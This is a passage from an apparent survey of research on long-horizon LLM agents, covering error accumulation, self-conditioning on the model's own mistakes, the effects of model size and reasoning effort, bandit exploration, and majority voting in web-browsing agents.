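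An agent has to notice an error before it can recover from it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the original error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These figures cover only failed runs, so they don't give an overall recovery rate, but they show that information about an error is often available and unused.

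### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested whether size helps a model carry out a long task when it has nothing to plan and no facts to recall. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The words served as the plan because they specified what to look up next.

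The experiment used Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, with 100 runs per model. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, so a one-step test would barely distinguish them. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, and the gains did not appear to shrink as the models grew.

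Even so, the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Models were nearly perfect at the lookup and the arithmetic when each was tested alone, so neither explains the mistakes by itself. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

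Larger models may do better partly because they contain redundant circuits whose errors average out. Sinha and colleagues tried to imitate this averaging by taking a majority vote among many answers from Gemma3-12B at each turn, allowing as many tokens in total as the same model would use for chain of thought. Voting helped only slightly and did not match the performance of a larger model.

Formatting accounts for part of the difference between sizes. Smaller models broke the answer format more often, and Qwen3-8B in particular wrote its working inside the answer tags. Sinha and colleagues counted this as an error, but format failures were not the main cause of the decline.

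### Learning from one's own mistakes, in the wrong sense

Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on, likely because the history grew longer, because it contained more of the model's own mistakes, or both. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Increasing model size largely removed this drop, and three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But even these models became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and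 a plausible continuation of a record full of mistakes contains more mistakes. Larger models may be better at picking up this pattern, which would explain why size does not prevent self-conditioning.

Reasoning models did not have this problem. With thinking switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the history was wrong as when every one was right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Another possible reason is that the harness deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so it cannot influence later ones. Gemma3 models using ordinary chain of thought still self-conditioned when their history included worked reasoning.

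Sinha and colleagues also tried two remedies that need no further training. Asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results, partly because the checks filled the space available for text and contained errors of their own. Showing the model only its most recent turns clearly helped. A running sum doesn't require the older turns, because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word, but in a game with a hidden map, dropping them would remove information the model needs.

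*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how persistent a single error can be. The models kept a ledger for up to 400 steps, numbering each record and marking any they had seen before. In one experiment, Serval added 10 to a number that Qwen3-8B had written earlier in the run. The model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

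Serval also compared model sizes with thinking turned off. After step 173, the chance of a first error in recognising old records was 1.3% per step for the 8B model, 0.16% for the 14B model and 0.05% for the 32B model, though there were too few errors to clearly distinguish the 14B and 32B models. The 32B model was less reliable when errors of any kind were counted. It failed within 25 steps in 5 of its 20 runs and completed all 400 steps without a failure in 6. It also lost count in two runs, which the 8B and 14B models never did.

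Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in less artificial tasks. They read annotated failures from three tests and found a similar pattern in about 20% of failures on general assistant questions, 33% on online shopping and 48% on household tasks in a text game. These are rough estimates, because it is often debatable which step was wrong.

### Thousands of steps in one reply

Sinha and colleagues also gave the models many words at once, asked for the final sum, and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Large size did not make up for a lack of written reasoning. Without it, DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, with about a trillion, could handle no more than six words, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, could handle over 100.

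The strongest reasoning models of 2025 differed widely:

| Model (2025) | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The last column comes from solving the horizon formula for $p$. It is only an equivalent figure, since a model that reasons can catch some errors before it answers. But it shows that a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per step can separate a horizon of 120 steps from one of more than 2,000.

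With ten words per turn and either thinking or chain of thought, larger Qwen3 and Gemma3 models still kept the total correct for more turns than smaller ones.

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a language model also tracks an exact state over many steps. It computes MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls, each of which depends on earlier ones. If each call were 99% accurate and the model could not recover from errors, it would succeed only 14% of the time.

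### Planning and exploration

The running sum tests only execution. The model doesn't have to plan or explore, nothing happens by chance, and the model's answers don't affect which word comes next. A larger model could therefore do better at this task without being any better at finding its way across a lake.

Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues (2026), in *LUMINA*, add planning and some exploration. They compared Qwen3 models of 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters in three games without chance:

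- In ListWorld, the model removes unwanted items from a list, working from left to right. Each removal shifts the positions of the items after it, and a wrong removal is permanent.
- In TreeWorld, it searches a branching structure for a hidden value by opening one node at a time.
- In GridWorld, it walks to a goal on a known map while avoiding holes, within a limited budget.

The models wrote a short chain of thought before each action, with the longer thinking mode switched off. Larger models did better in all three games. Success fell sharply as the games got longer, even though most individual moves were still good. In some settings, more than 60% of moves were optimal but the success rate was almost zero. The gap between move quality and success rate was especially large in ListWorld, where one error is fatal.

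Rakhsha and colleagues also gave the models help, after adjusting the difficulty so that models of different sizes started from similar success rates. A hint about the next step of an optimal plan helped all sizes about equally. Replacing the history with a summary of the current state helped the 4B and 8B models but harmed the 14B and 32B models. This suggests that larger models do better partly because they cope better with a long history, as in the running sum.

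In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues tested eight models on puzzles in which the player draws a line across a grid, one segment at a time, while obeying several rules. Qwen3-0.6B solved fewer than 6% of the puzzles and Qwen3-32B solved 10.6%. The largest model, GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters, solved 16.0%, while people solved 98%. Training also mattered, as a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to imitate a larger model solved only 5.2%.

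Kaesberg and colleagues then let the models undo their moves. GPT-OSS reached the end of the grid in 94% of puzzles, up from 85%, but the share it solved fell by 5.8 percentage points. The stronger models rarely went back, while several weaker ones did so often and gained one to three points. A larger model may therefore make fewer errors without being better at recovering from them.

### Tools and web pages

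Larger models also tend to do better than smaller ones from the same family in more practical tasks. *RecoAtlas* (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models the same tools for recommending products and found that performance improved steadily from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, with thinking on or off. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters were trained on the same travel-planning task with the same reward. The smaller model succeeded 33.1% of the time and the larger one 62.8%.

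A larger model's advantage can be hard to see in short tasks. *Fara-1.5* (2026) compares three sizes of a web-browsing agent and groups their runs by number of steps. Success rates hardly depended on size at most run lengths, and the larger models were ahead only in the longest runs. This fits the horizon formula, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of task length, because a run can also be long when the agent gets lost.

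Size is a poor predictor of performance across model families and generations. In *ToolTurns*, Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored within 0.4 points of GLM-5.2, with 744 billion, and beat Qwen3.5, with 397 billion, by 6.6 points. Newer training can evidently make up for a large difference in size.

### Learning from a prompt

*Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration* (Brooks, Walls and colleagues, 2022) is an early comparison of how well language models of different sizes learn a game as they play. The method left the model's weights unchanged and improved its play only by changing the prompt. A program stored every move and its result. Before each new move, the model used examples from this store to predict how the game would continue after each possible action, including the states, the rewards and its own later moves. The program added up the predicted rewards to estimate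 a Q-value for each action and chose the action with the highest value. Better moves then produced better examples for the next prompt.

Brooks and colleagues tested five models on six tiny tasks, such as a 3 by 3 maze and catching a falling ball. Only the largest model, a version of OpenAI's Codex, learned consistently. The others, including one with 30 billion parameters, learned nothing beyond the simplest task, finding the right position in a row of eight. But the models also differed in their training data, and Codex had trained on computer code, the format of the prompts. The experiment therefore suggests that size helps, but it can't separate the effect of size from that of training data.

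### Networks that learn only from rewards

Larger networks have often done worse when trained from scratch with reinforcement learning. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the scores of DQN and its improved version, Rainbow, fell consistently as their networks grew, and traced the problem to unstable gradients, the signals that adjust the weights. For agents that learn from images, *Mind the GAP!* (2025) attributes most of the damage to the layer that combines the visual features. Several changes help, including normalising the signals between layers and removing many of the connections, as *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) found that much deeper networks can help when an agent learns to reach goals without outside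 rewards. Training on recorded play is easier to scale, but *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) found large gains from 32 to 308 million parameters and little more at 736 million. A pretrained language model avoids much of this difficulty because it acquires most of its abilities by predicting text, before any training on rewards.

### When size shows in the return

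The two simple models of error explain why the same improvement can look large in one task and negligible in another. Suppose that a small model errs on 5% of steps and a large one on 2.5%:

| Task | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, every error fatal | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 27 steps, every error fatal | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 200 steps, every error fatal | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Long task, recovery rate 0.5 per step | 0.91 | 0.95 |

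The first three rows give the chance of finishing without an error, and the last gives the share of time on track. The gap between the models is widest at 27 steps, the large model's 50% horizon. Both models usually succeed at much shorter tasks and fail at much longer ones, so a study that tests only one length can miss a real difference.

Recovery narrows the gap between small and large models because each of the small model's extra errors sets it back only a few steps. Chance can narrow it too, since on slippery ice even a perfect player sometimes loses and some of a weaker player's bad moves turn out well. This makes the lack of a clear size effect in Duong and colleagues' control tasks less surprising.

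Larger models store more facts, which should also help in tasks that depend on them, such as a complicated game with published guides. Stored knowledge cannot supply facts that exist only in the environment, such as the positions of hidden holes on a new map. None of these comparisons varies only the need for knowledge, so the size of the benefit from stored facts is uncertain. The running sum shows that size can help even when the prompt contains every necessary fact.

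## Does longer reasoning before each action help?

In the running-sum task, written reasoning let models add up far longer lists and stopped them from repeating their earlier mistakes. But the prompt contained every fact the task required. In most sequential tasks, a model has to act to learn some of the facts, such as a button's average payoff or the contents of a web page.

*When Should Agents Think?* (2026) sets out the choice that a model faces at each step. Let $x_t$ be everything in the prompt before step $t$: the task and all earlier reasoning, actions and observations. The model can write reasoning $r_t$ and then choose an action, or choose an action directly:

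$$r_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_t),\quad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_t,r_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_t).$$

Because the model produces $r_t$ from $x_t$ alone, the reasoning contains no new evidence about a hidden state $s$:

$$P(s\mid x_t,r_t)=P(s\mid x_t).$$

Writing out its reasoning helps a model count, compare and work out consequences. An ideal player would not need this, because it would already have drawn every conclusion that $x_t$ supports. Reasoning should therefore help most when the prompt contains the answer but extracting it takes work, and least when one more action would reveal the missing fact. This may partly explain why Duong and colleagues saw no clear gain from a long-reasoning model in Frozen Lake without a map.

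### Ten buttons, fifty presses

Bandits are a good test of this because they require exploration but no planning. Schmied and colleagues tested Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on 64 bandits. Each bandit had ten buttons whose average payoffs were drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each press returned that button's average plus random noise. The model had 50 presses per bandit and received a list of its earlier presses and rewards. It either named a button at once or wrote a short chain of thought first.

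Without chain of thought, the 2B, 9B and 27B models all tried only about 25% of the buttons. With it, the 2B model tried 40%, and the two larger models tried 65%. The models did nearly all their exploring in the first ten presses, and extending the game to 100 presses did not lead to more.

If a player tries $k$ of the ten buttons and then always presses the best of those, its expected loss per press is roughly the expected maximum of ten draws from the normal distribution minus the expected maximum of $k$ draws.

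| Buttons tried | Average payoff of the best one tried | Loss per press |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (no chain of thought) | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 4 (2B) | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 6.5 (9B and 27B) | 1.31 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 |

By this estimate, chain of thought removes about two-fifths of the loss for the 2B model and nearly three-quarters for the larger models. The estimate doesn't account for noise, and it overstates the loss if a model stops exploring because it has found a good button.

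Schmied and colleagues call the remaining fault *greediness*, meaning that the models settle on the best button they have seen and leave others untried. Greediness is not always a mistake in a short game. With 20 buttons and 50 presses, the largest models tried only 45% of the buttons, yet the 9B and 27B models ended with less regret than UCB, the standard bandit algorithm, which must spend its first 20 presses trying each button once. With ten buttons, their regret was higher than UCB's.

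Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models behaved similarly. Chain of thought considerably increased the number of buttons they tried, but they also stopped exploring early. Llama 3 70B explored the most, while Qwen 2.5 7B tried more buttons than the 14B version. The button labels also affected exploration. Gemma2 27B tried almost 90% of the buttons when they had numbers instead of colours.

Greater size did reduce what Schmied and colleagues call *frequency bias*, the tendency to copy the most repeated action in the history. They took short histories of random play, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and recorded which button the model favoured next. The 2B model favoured the repeated button 96% of the time, even though the history contained a better one. The 27B model did so only 14% of the time, but it still didn't explore and mostly chose the button with the best results so far.

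### Knowing and doing

Perhaps the models did not know how to explore. To test this, Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B to follow the UCB algorithm explicitly. UCB gives each button $a$ the score

$$\text{UCB}_t(a)=\bar r_t(a)+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_t(a)}},$$

where $\bar r_t(a)$ is the button's average reward so far, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the player has pressed it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on exploration. An untried button has $N_t(a)=0$ and so an infinite score, which means that UCB tries every button before it repeats any.

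At each step, the model had up to 2,048 tokens to write out the algorithm, calculate the scores and choose a button. Its reasoning counted as correct if the right button had the highest score in its calculations. Its action counted as *optimal* if it pressed that button, and as *greedy* if it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

Schmied and colleagues report that 87% of the model's rationales were correct. After correct reasoning, however, the model acted greedily 64% of the time and optimally only about 24% of the time. They call this difference between reasoning and action the *knowing-doing gap*. The 64% figure appears in the paper's introduction. The paper also reports 58% for greedy actions and 21% for optimal ones, but these are shares of all steps, including those with incorrect reasoning.

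This gap is narrower than its name suggests, because an action counts as greedy only while some button is still untried. Once the model has tried every button, the greedy action is also the optimal one and counts as optimal. If a model never presses the last button, the same omission is counted again at every step.

In one sample reply, the model's reasoning went wrong between the calculation and the decision. The model calculated scores of about 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, both somewhat too low, and infinity for the untried buttons, which correctly ranked those buttons first. It then wrote that green had the highest value, left the others for later, and pressed green. The action matched the model's stated conclusion, but that conclusion contradicted its scores. Schmied and colleagues tried stronger wording, including a hint that an infinite score always beats a finite one, but got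 similar results.

### Getting a model to explore

The most effective remedy was to have the harness press every button once before the model took over, which required no extra reasoning. Regret fell sharply for all three model sizes, and in the first version of their paper Schmied and colleagues report that the 27B model almost matched UCB. The models could use information about all the buttons but did not reliably collect it themselves.

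Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning on their own reasoning. The training made reasoning and actions more likely when they led to higher rewards, and subtracted 5 points for a reply with no valid action. After 30,000 updates, the share of buttons the 2B model tried had risen by 12 percentage points, and its regret on new bandits was lower. In histories with at most ten repetitions, it chose the repeated button 35% of the time, down from 70%, though it still tended to copy longer runs. Adding a reward of 1 for the first press of each button worked better still, raising the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

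The benefit for the 9B model was less consistent. In one comparison, the untrained version had lower regret than the trained one, possibly because exploring reduces reward in a game of only 50 presses.

Training worked much better when the model could reason. Without chain of thought, the trained 2B model barely matched the untrained one with chain of thought. Reasoning length also mattered. With a limit of 16 or 64 tokens per reply, the 2B model learned to write short rationales that did not help. Raising the limit from the usual 256 tokens to 512 brought it up to the level of the trained 9B model. This is the study's clearest evidence that longer reasoning helps, but it also takes a lot of computation, since an episode of 50 presses at 500 tokens each can use 25,000 tokens.

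In a task this simple, however, a model can learn a good rule from examples and follow it without writing out its reasoning. Schmied and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 32,000 episodes played by UCB, either with the calculations written out or with the actions alone. Both versions had about as little regret as UCB.

The 2B model was also trained on tic-tac-toe, in which each move changes the board. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Against a random player, the model's average return rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against an optimal search program, it rose from −0.95, which means losing nearly every game, to 0, which means drawing on average. Without a list of legal moves in the prompt, the trained model's return against the random player was only 0.45. The experiment shows that training with reasoning can help in a task with changing states, but it did not vary the amount of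 reasoning.

### When more text makes a simple task harder

Adding the list of legal moves to the prompt helped in tic-tac-toe, but other additions can hurt performance. Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025) found this in three small grid worlds in *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*. An agent had 100 steps to reach a goal by turning and moving forward. Two grids were empty, and the third had a wall with one gap. The prompt always contained the full map.

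Yang and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B with a random policy and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm that changes its policy in small steps. They then added instructions to reason, and after that several kinds of feedback. The table shows success rates over 100 episodes.

| Policy | 5 by 5, empty | 16 by 16, empty | 9 by 9, with wall |
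|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44% | 11% | 6% |
| PPO | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama, basic prompt | 98% | 98% | 31% |
| Llama, chain of thought | 98% | 94% | 36% |
| Llama, chain of thought and effect of last move | 96% | 64% | 22% |
| Llama, chain of thought and all feedback | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, basic prompt | 80% | 100% | 29% |
| Qwen, chain of thought | 92% | 97% | 35% |
| Qwen, chain of thought and effect of last move | 0% | 82% | 0% |
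| Qwen, chain of thought and all feedback | 88% | 69% | 20% |

PPO trained for 30,000 to 3 million steps, whereas the language models had no training on the task. Even so, the third grid needs only one detour, and the language models usually failed to make it.

The instructions to reason made little difference, apart from Qwen's gain on the smallest grid. The reply format may explain this. Under the prompt, the model had to analyse the situation but return only a short record, with the action before the explanation. A model that followed these instructions would have committed to an action before writing any reasoning.

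Feedback had much larger effects. The most damaging kind was the model's own summary of its policy, which the harness inserted into the next prompt. Adding this summary alone cut Llama's success rate to 0% on all three grids, lower than random moves achieved. A policy can only do this badly by repeating useless actions, which suggests that one bad summary led to another, much as the models in the running sum built on their own mistakes. Qwen was less affected. Neither model needed this feedback, since the prompt already contained the map and the agent's position.

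Yang and colleagues also tested two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 14B and QwQ 32B, but asked each for a complete plan from the starting position instead of one action at a time. DeepSeek-R1 failed on all three grids. QwQ nearly solved the smallest grid, solved the largest and produced no plan for the one with the wall. But its successful plan was a Python sketch for a robot that slides until it hits a wall, which is not how the agent moves. These results can't be compared with the success rates in the table because each model had only one attempt per grid and the task was of a different kind.

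### Overthinking

A model can also reason at the expense of acting. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied this in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real software bugs by reading files, editing code and running tests. They defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning instead of seeking or using feedback from the environment, and described three forms of it:

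- In *analysis paralysis*, the agent keeps planning and makes little progress.
- In *rogue actions*, it issues a chain of dependent actions without waiting to see whether the first one worked.
- In *premature disengagement*, it stops because it has predicted the outcome and not checked it.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 3,900 runs by 19 models from 0 to 10 for these behaviours, without being shown whether the fix had worked. Its scores agreed well with those of four experts on a sample of 20 runs. Each extra point in a model's score was associated with a drop in the share of bugs fixed of about 8 percentage points among reasoning models and about 16 among other models. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 points and the others 2.2.

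OpenAI's o1 did better with more reasoning, fixing 29.1% of the bugs at high reasoning effort and 21.0% at low effort. Its overthinking score was slightly lower at high effort (2.4 compared with 2.8), so the score doesn't simply measure the amount of reasoning. It counts faults such as giving up early or acting without waiting for results, which lead a model to fix fewer bugs however long it reasons. Smaller models also had higher scores, so general weakness could account for part of the correlation between high scores and fewer fixed bugs.

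The way o1 called its tools mattered more than its reasoning effort. When o1 used its built-in format for tool calls instead of plain text, it fixed 47.7% of the bugs at high effort, and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole improvement, because the format raised o1's score on a separate test of tool use only from 36% to 41%.

High effort also cost more, at $1,400 for the whole test compared with $400 for low effort. Running low effort twice and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score fixed 27.3% of the bugs for $800. This shows that two low-effort attempts can come close to one high-effort attempt for 57% of the cost, though not that reasoning less is better.

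### More thought or more steps?

If reasoning cannot reveal hidden facts, it may be better to use the extra tokens for more actions. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested this on 62 tasks from WebArena, a set of realistic copies of websites such as a shop and a forum. Their agent, Gemma 3 12B, could take up to 30 steps. It completed 14.8% of the tasks when it gave each action directly and 23.8% when it wrote a chain of thought first.

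Shen and colleagues then compared ways of using more computation. In one, they prompted the agent to wait and think again, up to four times, after it finished reasoning about each step. This changed its action only 15% of the time, usually by reordering parts of the task, and the success rate levelled off at about 26%. In another, they prompted the agent only when it declared the task finished, and it could then continue acting. It changed its decision about 25% of the time, and the success rate rose to at least 28%. Voting among several candidate actions at each step used the most computation and helped the least.

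The results slightly favour interaction. A gain of five percentage points is about three tasks out of 62. The second method also includes extra thinking, since its message told the agent to pause and reconsider. Its advantage may come largely from catching agents that stop too soon, one of the faults Cuadron and colleagues describe. Too many checks confused the agent and led it to change correct answers. Combining the methods brought no further gain.

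Shen and colleagues next trained the agent to use extra steps well. After each round of practice, they fine-tuned it on the runs that a larger model judged successful. They compared fixed limits of 10 and 30 steps with a limit that grew from 10 to 30 during training, a method they call TTI (test-time interaction). They tested the agents on all 812 WebArena tasks and on 427 tasks from WebVoyager, which uses live websites.

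| Training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit growing from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

Training agents with the 30-step limit from the start did not work. They drifted into clicking aimlessly, probably because a long successful run contains many useless actions and the training rewards them all. With the growing limit, the agent first learned to finish simple tasks and only later to go back and search elsewhere. As its runs became longer, its reasoning before each action became shorter.

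More interaction did not always help. On Amazon and GitHub, the TTI agent did worse than some of the alternatives, partly because it went to a search engine when the site's own filters would have sufficed. It also sometimes ignored what it had found. In one task, it needed a repository from 2022, noted that the one it had found was from 2021 and did not qualify, and submitted it anyway. This knowing-doing gap is more obvious than the one in the bandit tasks, and Shen and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning at such moments might close it.

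### The same model at different settings

Many recent models have a setting for reasoning effort, which allows a cleaner test than comparing different models. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of conflicts between agents that operate computers, models that used more reasoning tokens completed fewer tasks, with a correlation of −0.70 across ten models. But raising effort from low to high significantly improved five of the ten, left four unchanged, and made only one worse. The negative correlation across models probably arises because models that do poorly on a task also use more reasoning tokens on it.

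The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. At high effort it got stuck in reasoning loops that used up its steps, and it reached the 20-step limit in 92% of its failed runs.

*Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on large-scale data work for companies, found that most of the benefit of longer reasoning often comes from the first increases in its length.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
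|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.6 | – | 20.5 | 25.4 |

The small drops are within the margin of error. Kimi K3, however, did not level off, gaining 10.1 points from low to high effort and another 5.8 at extra-high.

Extra reasoning can displace action, as it did in a newer version of Kimi. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high effort raised the overall scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On 28 tasks that test initiative, all of which Kimi could solve when working alone, its pass rate fell from 52% at the default setting to 27% at high effort. It wrote 26% more text per run but made 54 tool calls instead of 89. In the runs it failed, it almost never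 mentioned the problem, which suggests that it had not found it. Kimi made fewer observations because it made fewer tool calls, and the additional reasoning could not make up for the missing information.

Thinking before acting can hurt when a model treats its own guesses as observations, as in three cases from *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026). With thinking switched on, one agent did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, whereas the version without thinking had run code. Another settled on a likely answer and searched for confirmation of it, when a neutral search would have found the right one. A third concluded that an online document was inaccessible and never tried to open it.

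The effect of reasoning also depends on the kind of action. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus as controllers of simulated bodies. Thinking before each action improved perception and planning but significantly lowered success in tasks that require precise movement, such as alignment and navigation.

Longer reasoning can also hurt by delaying the action. Ordinary tests pause the environment while the model reasons, but traffic and opponents in real-time games keep moving. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) addresses this by running two agents together, one that reacts quickly and one that plans at length. The fast agent can read the plan before it is finished. The combination did better than either agent alone. So did a simpler version, built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which the fast agent saw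 only finished plans.

Even when the environment waits for the agent, the best amount of reasoning varies from task to task. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks, including exam questions and software repair. Higher effort often raised the overall success rate, but it could make a model fail tasks it had solved at lower effort. Switching reasoning off did not reliably save money, because agents then took more steps and had to reread a growing history at each one. A better policy was to start at the lowest effort and raise it only after a failure, which did at least as well as constant top effort for every model and benchmark. This policy requires a reliable check of the result and a chance to try again, so it is better suited to programs that can be tested than to moves that can't be undone.

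## Do majority voting and best-of-N help when actions come in sequence?

A model can use extra computation to produce several candidates instead of reasoning for longer, and the harness then keeps one. For an exam question, the candidates are answers. In a sequential task, the harness can either sample several actions at each step and carry out one, or let the model play several whole episodes and keep the best.

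Choosing among candidate actions is possible in almost any task, because the rejected actions never reach the environment. Choosing among whole episodes requires a simulator or a way to reset the environment, because every attempt has to start from the same situation and failed attempts must do no harm. For example, an agent can play Frozen Lake eight times and count only the best game, but it can't answer a customer's complaint eight times and keep only the best reply, because the customer would receive all of them.

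### Voting on each action

Suppose that there are two possible actions, that one of them is right, and that each sample picks it with probability $p$, independently of the others. A majority vote among five samples is right when at least three of them are, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

If $p=0.80$, the vote is right 94% of the time. In a task with 20 such steps where any error is fatal, voting raises the chance of finishing from about 1% to 30%. But if $p=0.40$, voting lowers accuracy to 32%, because it makes the model's most common choice even more common. This may be why voting without chain of thought did poorly in Duong and colleagues' control tasks.

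The samples all come from the same model reading the same prompt, so their errors are rarely independent. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) consider a simple case where all the samples copy a single draw with probability $\rho$ and are otherwise independent. If one sample errs with probability $\varepsilon$ (less than a half), the error rate of the vote falls towards $\rho\varepsilon$, rather than zero, as samples are added. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\rho=0.3$, this floor is 0.06. Even with unlimited samples per vote, the model then completes the 20 steps only 29% of the time, slightly less often than with five independent samples. Other patterns of shared error can raise or lower the floor, even with the same correlation between samples.

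Votes for the right action can also split when the model expresses it in several ways. With many possible actions, the one with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Suppose 45% of samples type the right search query, in three wordings that get 15% each, and 25% click the same wrong link. A single sample is right 45% of the time, but a vote over enough samples almost always picks the wrong link.

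The most common action may also be a poor one for reasons unrelated to wording. In Schmied and colleagues' bandit tasks, the model usually pressed a familiar button even after correctly working out that it should first press one it hadn't tried, so majority voting would probably have made it greedier.

### More votes on web pages

*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (Lee, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) measured how voting on each action affects a web-browsing agent built on gpt-oss-120b, using two benchmarks. An extra model call grouped actions that meant the same thing before the votes were counted. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks, which usually take 8 to 12 steps, and a program checks the result. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on real websites, averaging 17.4 steps, and a language model judges the result.

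| Samples per step | WebArena-Lite: success | Tokens per task | Online-Mind2Web: success | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 96,000 | 22.6% | 169,000 |
| 5 | 42.4% | 460,000 | 20.2% | 888,000 |
| 10 | 43.2% | 920,000 | 17.9% | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 43.0% | 1.8 million | 15.1% | 3.6 million |

On WebArena-Lite, the first five samples brought most of the gain, and the remaining fifteen added almost nothing. On Online-Mind2Web, voting lowered the score by 7.5 points over 300 tasks. Lee and colleagues ran that test only once, but the drop is about 2.4 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

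The researchers suspect that votes split between similar actions in the longer episodes. The grouping step was instructed to keep actions separate when in doubt, so similar actions could still have split the vote. On a third set of tasks, GoBrowse, voting without any grouping lowered success from 83.3% with one sample to 80.1% with 32, which shows that split votes can reduce success. But the Online-Mind2Web tasks are also harder, and the agent's most common action may be wrong more often there.

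### Spending computation on contested steps

Voting doesn't take into account the reasons for each action, so Lee and colleagues tried an *arbiter*, an extra call in which the same model is given the page, the earlier actions and the list of candidates, and picks one. With five candidates per step, the arbiter raised success on Online-Mind2Web to 27.4%, from 20.2% with plain voting, but made almost no difference on WebArena-Lite (42.8%, compared with 42.4%). Taking a vote among ten arbiters raised success to 30.7% on Online-Mind2Web and 44.6% on WebArena-Lite, but both rates fell with twenty arbiters.

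Arbiters sometimes overrule a good consensus. In one task, the agent was looking for meat substitutes in an online grocery, and nine of its ten candidate actions were to scroll down, which was correct. The arbiter clicked on "Pantry Staples" instead, and the agent never recovered. Lee and colleagues counted the steps on which an arbiter overruled a clear majority. The agent succeeded in 46.9% of runs with no such step, 36.6% of runs with one, and 29.6% of runs with two or more. Part of this difference may arise because failing runs tend to be longer, which gives the arbiter more chances to overrule a majority.

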